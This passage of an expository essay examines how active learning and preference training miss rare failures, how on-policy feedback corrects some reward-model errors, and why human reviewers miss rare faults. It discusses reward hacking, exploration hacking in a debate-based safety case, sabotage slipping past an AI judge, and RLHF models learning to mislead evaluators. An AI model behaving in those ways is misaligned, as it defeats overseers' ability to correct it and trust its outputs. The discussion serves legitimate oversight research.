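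CAL works only if some classifier labels every example correctly. No threshold does so in the four-group example, and once people have labelled a positive example in B and a negative one in C, the version space is empty. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) solves this problem with an algorithm now called DHM. For each new example, DHM fits two classifiers to the data so far, one required to label the example positive and the other negative. If one has a much higher error rate, DHM infers the other's label. If the gap is small, a person supplies the label. The gap needed to infer a label shrinks as data accumulate.

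If a threshold labels an example in the middle of A as positive, it also misclassifies the right half of A. This raises the error rate by 22.5 percentage points, so DHM can soon infer that the example is negative. For an example in the middle of B, the best threshold that labels it negative has an error rate only 2.5 points higher than the best one that labels it positive. DHM therefore keeps requesting labels in B until it can reliably detect this gap. By the paper's formula, this takes roughly 60,000 examples at 95% confidence, about 3,000 of them from B. By then the data clearly favour the better threshold.

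DHM also adds the inferred labels to its data. This keeps the data representative, whereas uncertainty sampling fills its training set with examples from C. An inferred label can be wrong, but all the classifiers still under consideration agree on it, so the mistake changes their error rates equally and doesn't affect their ranking.

Outside simple cases, these guarantees take many labels and a lot of computation. Dasgupta notes that the available formulas for the required gap are extremely loose for most kinds of classifier, so people label far too many examples. In a simulation with ten-dimensional data, DHM needed fewer than 70 labels for 500 examples, but only with an ideal gap that no one could calculate without already knowing the best classifier. DHM also needs to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is often computationally infeasible, though methods that weight examples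 by importance can avoid this.

Another remedy, from Dasgupta and Hsu, is for the algorithm to choose clusters instead of individual examples. People then label examples drawn at random from each chosen cluster. The algorithm treats a whole cluster as one class only when enough of those labels agree, so a group like B cannot go untested just because it is far from the current boundary.

### Evidence that deep classifiers avoid the problem

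Most of the results so far come from theory or older, simpler classifiers. Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, tested whether the bias carries over to neural networks. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets with between 120,000 and 3.6 million training examples, mostly using a small, fast neural classifier called FastText.zip. In each round they chose the texts whose predicted probabilities had the highest entropy, meaning the probabilities were spread most evenly over the classes.

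Prabhu and colleagues checked for class bias by calculating the entropy of the true labels in the final sample, which is highest when every class is equally common. The entropy was 1.33 out of a possible 1.39 on AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, and 2.51 out of 2.64 on DBPedia, which has 14 classes. The starting examples also made little difference to which texts were selected. On AG News, two samples with different starting sets shared 69% of their texts, compared with 70% for samples with the same starting set and 4% for random samples. The researchers conclude that the biases found with traditional models do not seem to carry over to deep ones.

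The design of the experiments may explain much of this result. The classes in each of the eight datasets are equally common, so a random starting set is unlikely to leave one out. Even with DBPedia's 14 classes, 100 random texts would miss a given class less than once in a thousand tries. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that predates deep learning, also produced balanced final samples, although its individual batches were more lopsided. Balanced final samples are therefore not evidence of an advantage specific to neural networks.

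The measure also covers only classes, not the clusters within them. In the four-group example, the queries in C are about half negative and half positive, so the learner that never labels anything in B would get a nearly perfect score. The study excludes settings where new classes or kinds of example appear over time, though these are the closest to the setting of a deployed AI model.

The type of classifier may matter too. In *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022) used active learning to decide when engineers should inspect structures such as bridges. Generative classifiers, which model what the data in each class look like, led to worse maintenance decisions as biased labels accumulated. Discriminative classifiers, which model only how to tell the classes apart, still led to good decisions. But the Reuters and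 named-entity studies used discriminative classifiers and still missed clusters and classes, so the type of classifier cannot be the whole explanation.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested the missed cluster effect by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier. One task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. They started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones, all aimed at Muslims. After ten rounds of 100 labels each, they measured how much hate speech against the other seven religious categories the classifier found, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

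| How the next comments were chosen | Hate speech found, omitted groups | Hate speech found, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

*F1 combines precision and recall in one score, with 1 as the best possible.*

Least confidence is ordinary uncertainty sampling. BALD selects comments on which randomly altered copies of the classifier disagree, and BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. Discriminative active learning trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. It does not use the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it can still pick comments that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

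Most of the difference doesn't show up in the F1 scores. BADGE and discriminative active learning both had F1 scores statistically indistinguishable from the highest, yet one found 10% of the hate speech against the omitted groups and the other found 55%. No strategy produced a good classifier, since precision was below 0.2 for all of them.

Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of least confidence to the mechanism in the four-group example, in which the classifier confidently rejects the missing groups, so the method rarely selects them. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the cause. Least confidence selected about 27 hateful comments aimed at the omitted groups, while random sampling would be expected to find only about ten new hateful comments of any kind. Yet least confidence produced the worse classifier, which also did much worse on hate speech against Muslims, even though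 its training data had included such comments from the start. The classifier seems to have been poor at the task as a whole, as well as on the missing groups.

On AG News, the same researchers found almost no problem. They started with world news and left out sport, and the classifiers trained with active strategies still found 86–91% of the sports stories, compared with only 56% under random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier could already separate the AG News topics well, so it needed only a few sports stories to learn the rest. This fits Prabhu and colleagues' result, also on AG News. It also fits a broader finding in *On the Fragility of Active Learners* (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024), which reports about 1,000 text-classification experiments in which active learning helped only in a narrow set of circumstances. Neural networks can still neglect groups of cases, and the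 risk seems greatest when the target is rare, varied and hard to recognise.

### How far the comparison with preference training goes

Preference training can fail in a similar way, because when a model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, that confidence can keep the case from the people who would correct it. But the two methods neglect different cases. Uncertainty sampling avoids anything the classifier labels confidently, whether positive or negative. Preference training steers the policy away from low-scoring answers, so its equivalent of group B could be a correct explanation that most labellers rejected early on.

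Another difference is that group B remains 5% of the pool however long the active learner ignores it, so 100 random examples would have a 99% chance of including at least one from the group. In the earlier example of three kinds of answer, the third kind also began at 5%, but preference training cut it to 0.14%. A random sample of 100 answers from the trained policy would have only a 13% chance of including one. Random sampling from the pool can reveal the cases an active learner has missed at any time, but random sampling from the current policy mostly returns answers that training has already favoured. To see the others, overseers would need answers from the reference model or an earlier version of the policy.

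This change in the pool can also be good, because once the policy stops giving a bad answer, users no longer receive it. The active learner, by contrast, goes on misclassifying all of group B, so the comparison with active learning makes preference training look worse than it is in this respect.

Prompts are closer to a fixed pool, because training does not make any of them rarer if developers keep drawing at random from the same collection. A gap in that collection, such as the scarcity of coding questions in the Anthropic study, is more like a poor starting set. The gap could widen through a feedback loop if people stopped asking for things the model did badly.

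DHM's guarantee does not apply to online preference training, because it requires all the examples to come from one fixed distribution, and in online training the answers come from a different policy in each round. Developers can still compare several models that fit the same labels, for instance by having people judge the pairs of answers on which reward models disagree. BALD's poor result is a reason for caution, since its altered copies all come from one trained network and may share its mistakes. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons could also share mistakes, and they can only disagree about answers that have been generated.

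## Which errors on-policy feedback corrects and which it leaves

On-policy feedback tends to correct a reward model's overrating of bad outputs but not its underrating of good ones, because people judge only what the policy currently produces. Training makes an overrated output more common, so people soon read it and mark it down. An underrated output becomes rarer, so people stop providing the labels that would correct its score.

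### Overrated, underrated and never judged

Suppose that, for every prompt, the reference model gives a bad answer once in ten million samples and its usual answer the rest of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer 3 points higher than the usual one. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(3/β).

| β | Increase in odds | Share of the trained policy's outputs | Chance that 10,000 labelled outputs contain none |
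|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | 0.0002% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 0.004% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 163,000 times | 1.6% | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million times | 25% | practically zero |

At β = 0.5, training has made the bad output 400 times as common, yet a sample of 10,000 labelled outputs still has a two-in-three chance of containing none. A service that gives ten million answers a day would produce it about 400 times a day. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 makes this error more harmful but also easier to find, because about 160 of the 10,000 labelled outputs would be bad, and people could hardly overlook them.

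Those 160 outputs are enough to correct the score. If the bad output should score 2 points less than the usual answer, labellers will reject it in about 140 of its 160 comparisons, which is enough to estimate the gap to within about half a point. Training on the corrected score then reduces the output's share to about one in 30 billion. The next round of labels will not include it, so only the old labels record that it is bad.

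Suppose the reference model gives a correct but unusual answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 points below the usual answer, though both deserve the same score. At β = 0.5, the unusual answer's share falls to one in 40,000, and at β = 0.25 to one in 16 million. Weakening the penalty therefore hides this underrated answer, although it exposed the overrated output.

A reward model can also overrate an output that training still makes rarer. Suppose a piece of dangerous advice deserves 10 points less than the usual answer but gets only 1 point less, and the reference model gives it once in 10,000 times. At β = 0.5, training cuts its share to about one in 74,000. That looks like progress, and a sample of 10,000 labeled outputs would have an 87% chance of not including the advice. But the same service would still give it about 135 times a day, while a correct score would have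 made it practically disappear. The reward model's error here is 9 points, compared with 5 for the bad output that people caught. Whether people notice an output depends on how its score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and the size of the error matters only through its effect on that comparison.

KL divergence can be low even when a few outputs have become far more common. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a divergence of D can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to exp(D/π), where π is the output's new probability. With a divergence of only 0.1, an output that now appears 1% of the time could have started at about one in two million. In the example with β = 0.25, the divergence is about 0.18.

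### Why fresh outputs help

Researchers adopted online feedback largely to deal with overrating. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that it kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, such as the one behind the endless Pong rallies. Their robotics experiments also suggest that correction depends on how varied the policy's behaviour is. They adjusted a bonus for randomness because their training algorithm could explore too little when the reward function changed. A policy that has settled on one behaviour has few alternatives to try when people start rating that behaviour lower.

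According to Wolf and colleagues, the Anthropic team that updated its models weekly in 2022 had reward models that were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had few labels. Training pushes the policy towards those scores, so regularly labelling new outputs supplied the missing data.

Offline training can go wrong even when it fits its data almost perfectly. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, of which the reference model produces only two. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If β is 0.1 and the scores of both labelled answers are 0.01 too low, each answer gets about 90.5% of the probability it should have. Because probabilities add up to 1, the other 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has labelled and the reference model never produces.

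A KL penalty computed on the policy's own outputs would rule out a policy whose divergence from the reference model is infinite. Song and colleagues use such cases to prove that offline methods like DPO need the reference model to cover the outputs of every possible policy. Online training needs it to cover only the outputs of policies within a limited divergence from it. This requires no new human labels, because the penalty alone keeps the policy near outputs that people have judged.

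Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training on four public datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Offline training fitted the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. Online training first used the same comparisons to train a smaller judge model, which then compared the policy's new outputs. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as the divergence grew.

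The online policies seem to have done better mainly because the outputs being judged were close to those they were producing at the time. Tang and colleagues tested whether a wider range of outputs explained the advantage by saving all the outputs and labels from an online run and training an offline policy on them in random order. This closed little of the gap on three datasets but much of it on the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Training offline on outputs from the best online policies didn't help much, but training on data resembling the policy's outputs at the start of training did.

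This also limits what the policy learns. Tang and colleagues tested whether training had shifted each policy towards the preferred answer in the original pairs. The offline policies got 60–70% of the pairs right, while the online policies got about half right or slightly fewer, no better than guessing. The smaller judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the comparisons the judge had learned from. An online policy can thus write better answers without getting better at ranking the answers in the old dataset, so an overseer shouldn't take better answers as evidence of better ranking.

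### When narrowing makes labels more informative

A narrower sample can be the better one if it concentrates labels on the choices that still matter. Kim and colleagues, whose proof came up earlier, call this the coverage improvement principle. In their simplified setting, a list of weights on features of the outputs determines each policy. The target is the optimal policy for people's true preferences. Each round has three steps:

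1. The current policy writes n pairs of answers.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. DPO uses those choices to fit new weights.

The squared distance between the new weights and the target's weights is at most a constant times C/n, where C measures how poorly the policy that wrote the answers covers the target. C = 1 means perfect coverage. Policies closer to the target have a smaller C, so each batch makes the next one more informative.

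The main theorem applies if each batch is large enough relative to the initial value of C. The distance to the target then shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size but not on the initial coverage. An offline learner that samples only from the reference model does not improve this way, because the coverage of its data stays fixed.

Offline training needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring the weights within a distance ε of the target. Online training needs about the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the target can be from the starting weights. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means a million comparisons offline and about 50,000 online, in five batches of 10,000. These figures leave out constants that can be large, so they illustrate the rates but can't be used as a labelling budget.

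Both approaches still need roughly C comparisons to get started, since the first outputs come from the reference model. If that model almost never gives a good answer, on-policy sampling will at first produce almost none to learn from. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with R and could be about 22,000 at R = 10 and about 485 million at R = 20.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The model must be able to represent the target policy, or an extra error remains. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a single reward function. Kim and colleagues point out that if the labels come from different preferences, the policy will converge to those instead. A mistake that most labellers share therefore becomes part of the target, and better coverage only makes the policy converge to it faster.

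Better coverage of the desired policy does not always mean better coverage of failures. C compares how much each feature varies in the target's outputs and in the sample. Suppose one feature marks a failure that appears in 1% of the reference model's outputs and one in ten million of the target's. A sample from the target has perfect coverage, with C = 1, but people would have to read about ten million outputs to find one example of the failure. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the reference model would contain about ten examples.

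Another assumption with a similar consequence is that the target's outputs vary along every feature by at least some amount λ. The required batch size grows as 1/λ. In this example the failure feature has a variance of about one in ten million, so λ can't be larger than that, and the theorem would require batches 100,000 times as large as with a λ of 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the desired policy almost never fails in a particular way and the model still has to learn how bad that failure is. Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that removes the assumption about λ by mixing in a fixed set of varied outputs.

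The experiments support the claim about the desired policy. One compared five rounds of online DPO with five passes over the outputs from the first round, on a summarisation task with a reward model in place of people. The online policy improved markedly, while the offline one stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32% against a stronger model. Three passes of offline training raised this to 41%, while three online rounds raised it to 45%. These are averages over ordinary prompts, so they show that typical answers improved but provide little evidence about rare failures.

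### Four rounds of correction

Correcting one round of errors can create new ones, because the policy then moves towards outputs that nobody has judged. In their four-round study, Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters against learned reward models with 70 million, and used a reward model with 7 billion to simulate the human judge. Because the simulated judge could score any output, they could check throughout training whether the learned reward still predicted the judge's preferences. They repeated most of the experiments eight times from different random starting points.

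In the first round, the judge's average score rose and then collapsed, becoming negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies trained on updated labels kept a positive score at those divergences. The gap between the learned reward and the judge's score narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Every method Wolf and colleagues used still left some overrating after four rounds.

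They tried three ways of combining the labels:

- train each reward model on the latest round only;
- train it on all the labels collected so far;
- train it on an equal sample from each round, keeping the total fixed.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by using the labels from every round, which helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. This fits the earlier example, in which people correct an overrated output and it disappears from the next batch. Each reward model was trained from the same initial model, so one trained only on the latest round could repeat a mistake that people had already corrected.

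But much of the advantage probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model with all the labels had been trained on about four times as many comparisons as the others. The equal sample, which kept some old labels without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The experiment doesn't show how useful an old label is compared with a new one, so a developer with a fixed budget couldn't use it to choose between them.

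Combining old reward models required fewer resources than training on all the old labels, but averaging their scores or weights gave no clear improvement over using the latest reward model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results from keeping all the labels. It seems that combining old models can preserve earlier corrections, but only if each model is good enough.

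The starting policy mattered too. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable, and Bai and colleagues had done the same in 2022. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy instead, it began exploiting the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the same labelling method led to steady improvement when each round restarted from the original model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, saying that after so much training the policy's outputs varied too little for it to find better ones. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steadier progress but did not fix the worst runs.

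Kim and colleagues identify a related problem in methods that make each round's policy the reference for the next. If the reward model stays the same, the best policy after K rounds is proportional to π₀ × exp(K × r/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. In the earlier example, two rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the overrated output from 0.004% to 1.6%, so people would probably discover it in the second round. The underrated answer would fall from one in 40,000 to one in 16 million over the same two rounds. REBEL, a method of this kind, reached its highest win rate in their third round and declined over the next two.

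Even with good data handling, the learned reward is reliable only over the range of outputs that people have judged. Wolf and colleagues measured how much the distribution of its scores differed from that of a simulated judge's scores. The mismatch fell as the policy approached the kinds of output in the labelled data, then grew again as the policy moved further from the reference model. This growth occurred in all four rounds and was fastest in the first. Each round of labels extends the range over which the scores are reliable, but further training can still take the policy outside it.

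Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's outputs and refitting the reward model gives the same reward model again. Earlier theory guarantees that repeating these steps converges to a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. RLHF generally doesn't meet this condition. In the earlier example, doubling the bad output's lead in score would have raised its share 400-fold, just as halving β did. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about outputs that its policy never produces, because refitting would never test their scores.

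These results are a favourable case because the simulated judge applied the same standard in every round, without the effects of fatigue. The study also measured average scores on 2,000 test prompts. With one answer per prompt, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would have an 82% chance of not appearing at all. The experiment is good evidence that repeated labelling reduces common overrating, but it was not designed to show what happens to rare errors.

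### Accuracy on a fixed set can mislead

Developers often choose a reward model by testing it on a fixed set of labelled pairs, all weighted equally. During training, however, an error matters more if the policy can find outputs that exploit it, and those outputs may not resemble anything in the test.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this gap in creative writing. They used generative reward models, which are language models that state which of two stories is better. Their standard of quality was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They used its labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave their verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

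The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But when the smaller judges guided online training, the ones that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. At their peaks, those policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, enough to win about two in three head-to-head comparisons. The 95% interval for the advantage excluded zero in five of the eight cases. These intervals reflect uncertainty in the ratings but not variation between training runs.

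More accurate versions of the same judge could also give worse results. One judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, yet the earlier version trained a better policy. Raychev and colleagues note that where a judge makes mistakes matters as well as how often. They could not identify the cause of the reversal, because the two types of judge differed in how they learned as well as in whether they reasoned.

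The reference judge may have affected the ranking too. This 32-billion-parameter model also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that did better. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the policies trained by the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm or overturn the ranking. The study gives a good reason to test reward models inside the training loop but only a weak reason to prefer judges that don't reason.

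In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. Anyone reading a few dozen of them would notice, but neither the judge guiding the training nor the reference judge penalised the repetition enough to prevent it. A pattern can therefore appear in every sample and still go uncorrected if the judge doesn't count it as a fault.

### When continued training can catch up

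All these gaps might be tolerable if developers could fix each failure soon after it appeared. Paul Christiano (2021) makes this argument in *Low-stakes alignment* for situations where a few bad decisions can't do serious damage. If users start asking new kinds of question, the model may answer badly for a while, but developers then collect judgements on those answers and retrain it, so the total harm stays small. They don't have to anticipate every unusual prompt, so a narrow sample is less of a problem.

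In the formal version, ρ is the largest possible loss from one bad decision, k is the number of decisions made before new data affect the model, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always acts as people want, within a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision falls over time. If a bad decision costs at most $1 and the delay is 1,000 decisions, that limit, leaving out the constant, is $1 per decision after a million decisions and 10 cents after 100 million.

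Christiano derives this by comparing the model's actual output at each step with the output people would want, assuming the model behaves well from then on. The differences add up to the total loss. Known results about online learning limit that sum if the training signal is perfect and the training problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, but Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them as long as the desired model is not much harder to find than the one training would otherwise produce.

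The argument also assumes that the model sometimes acts at random, so that the value of each alternative output is well defined. A policy that has narrowed to almost one answer per prompt has very little of this randomness, so it may keep giving an acceptable answer while a much better one stays too rare for anyone to judge. The argument best handles the case where users' questions change and a bad output becomes common, because feedback can then correct it.

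People label only a small fraction of a deployed model's outputs, whereas the formal argument assumes training on every decision. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million answers and a service gives ten million answers a day. If people judge 1,000 random answers a day, they will take about 1,000 days on average to find the failure, and it will have happened about 10,000 times by then. Waiting another week for retraining would add only 70 more cases. Faster retraining would therefore barely help, because nearly all the delay comes from discovering the failure.

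Having a machine judge every output would shorten that delay. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Two copies of the system debate whether an answer or action is right, and a model trained to imitate human judges decides which copy wins. The developers evaluate every action and retrain the system regularly. The system works in an isolated data centre, which the developers reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours so that mistakes can't easily build up.

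Even then, the judging process will have some error rate ε′. Buhl and colleagues add a term for this, making the limit on total loss proportional to ρk√T + ρε′T. The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so more training never removes it. With ρ at $1 and ε′ at 0.1%, it adds $1,000 for every million decisions. Because nobody knows where the judging fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible. Their case for safety then depends on serious sabotage requiring more bad actions than the system could get past the judge in one run.

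They also need evidence that training has explored all high-reward strategies. A capable model might avoid certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, a problem known as exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that would expose its own false claims. That counterargument is like the unjudged output from the start of the section, but the model's own behaviour keeps it rare. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to obtain such evidence reliably and call this a major gap in their argument.

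The argument fails when a single decision can do lasting damage. If a system can leak private records or disable its own retraining in one step, developers may have no chance to learn from the mistake. As one response, Buhl and colleagues suggest generating several candidate actions, judging them and training on the results before carrying any out. This would lower the chance of a bad action, but they don't think it would fully solve the problem, because even a small remaining error rate may be unacceptable.

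On-policy feedback can also fail to correct slow damage. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, things can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining would not fix this, because people would read the outputs and approve them.

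## How reviewers judge when failures become rare or look approved

Overseers find a failure only if it reaches a reviewer and the reviewer recognises it. On average,

failures detected = failures sampled × chance that a reviewer recognises one.

Coverage loss makes failures less likely to appear in the samples that reviewers see. Reviewers' sensitivity, the chance that they notice a failure when it does appear, can fall too. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and training on human approval tends to leave the failures that people don't notice.

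### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial airport baggage-screening task and varied the prevalence, the share of images that contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

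Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept the share of cancers near 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing that it was a study, they missed 12%. The session differed from clinical work in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

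People may miss rare targets because these are harder to tell from everything else, or because people demand more evidence before they report one. False alarms help separate the two explanations, because someone who demands more evidence raises fewer of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the evidence people demanded, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

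The mammogram study fits this pattern only loosely. Under the standard model, if only the reporting threshold had changed, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as detection fell from 88% to 70%. They fell only to 20%, so something else may have contributed, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible is right to demand more evidence when failures are rare. If half of all outputs are failures, a warning sign justifies a report whenever it is more common in failures than in good outputs. If only 1% are failures, the sign has to be 99 times as common in failures. But if missing a failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold returns to what it was when half of outputs were failures. Payment can partly offset the effect of low prevalence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards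 for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

As targets become rarer, people also give up the search sooner, looking at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

People's chance of spotting a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees ordinary failures every day could still miss a kind that turns up once in a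 thousand outputs.

### Planting known targets

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, such as forcing people to respond more slowly or having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. This also raised false alarms.

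Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted targets through the task instead of showing them in a single burst. People searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. Detection in the ordinary displays improved about as much as it did with a single burst, and false alarms stayed rare.

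However, when people searched for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking suggested this was because the planted letters drew people's gaze towards similar shapes. In another experiment, the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

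Airports already use planted targets. A system called threat image projection adds a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test once they spot it. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in breast screening, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

For AI outputs, the equivalent is to put known failures in the review queue. If the letter experiments are a guide, planting answers with invented citations would help reviewers catch other invented citations but might not help them catch insecure code.

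### When people widen the category instead

People can also over-report something when it becomes rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some participants, who then started to call purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent.

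Of the seven studies, the one most similar to reviewing text had participants judge 240 research proposals as an ethics board would. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Which effect to expect depends on what people know and how clear the standard is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review the evidence, which supports roughly this pattern:

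| What people know | Clear standard, such as a gun in a bag | Unclear standard, such as an unethical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right, or how rare targets are | More misses | More misses |
| Neither | More misses, but a smaller rise | A wider category |

Feedback has this effect because it keeps confirming that "no" was the right answer, so people learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers could also mean that they are being too strict.

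Many real tasks fall between the two columns. Lyu and colleagues had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals identify abnormal blood cells while prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups demanded more evidence before calling a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. People who had feedback first stayed cautious in the next set of images, even though half of the cells were abnormal again at the start. Reviewers used to batches with few failures might likewise be too cautious about flagging failures in an audit full of them.

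If reviewers broaden what they count as a failure, the number of flags understates progress. Suppose clear failures fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, while 200 borderline outputs remain and reviewers go from flagging 10% of those to flagging 30%. The number of flags falls only from 120 to 70. Labels from different rounds would also follow different standards, so pooling them could work less well with human reviewers than it did with Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge.

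### How far these findings apply to AI outputs

Most of these experiments used images that people judged within seconds. Checking a long answer for a false claim takes knowledge and reasoning, and a reviewer can look things up, so the direction of the effects is more likely to apply to AI review than their size. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn whether they were right, but they may know from experience that failures are rare. It seems reasonable to expect that when failures are rare, reviewers will miss a larger share of them where the standard is clear, as with broken code or a wrong drug dose, and use a broader definition of failure where it is vague, as with tone or mild harm.

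Labellers who choose the better of two answers don't have to decide whether a failure is present. Becker and colleagues describe a similar change to visual search, in which people picked the item that looked most like the target. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back in a later study that added a second step asking whether the chosen item was a target. Comparisons may therefore avoid the higher threshold, but they don't record whether the winning answer was also faulty.

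When standards are vague, it is unclear what counts as recognising a failure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines people's ratings in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Failures that look correct

The share of failures that reviewers recognise can fall even if reviewers stay equally careful and no individual failure becomes harder to spot. Suppose a batch contains 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers recognise 90% of the obvious failures and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If training on their judgements cuts the obvious failures to 5 and the subtle ones to 60, they will recognise about 35% of those that remain.

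Training might also make failures more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument for its choice. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

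| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

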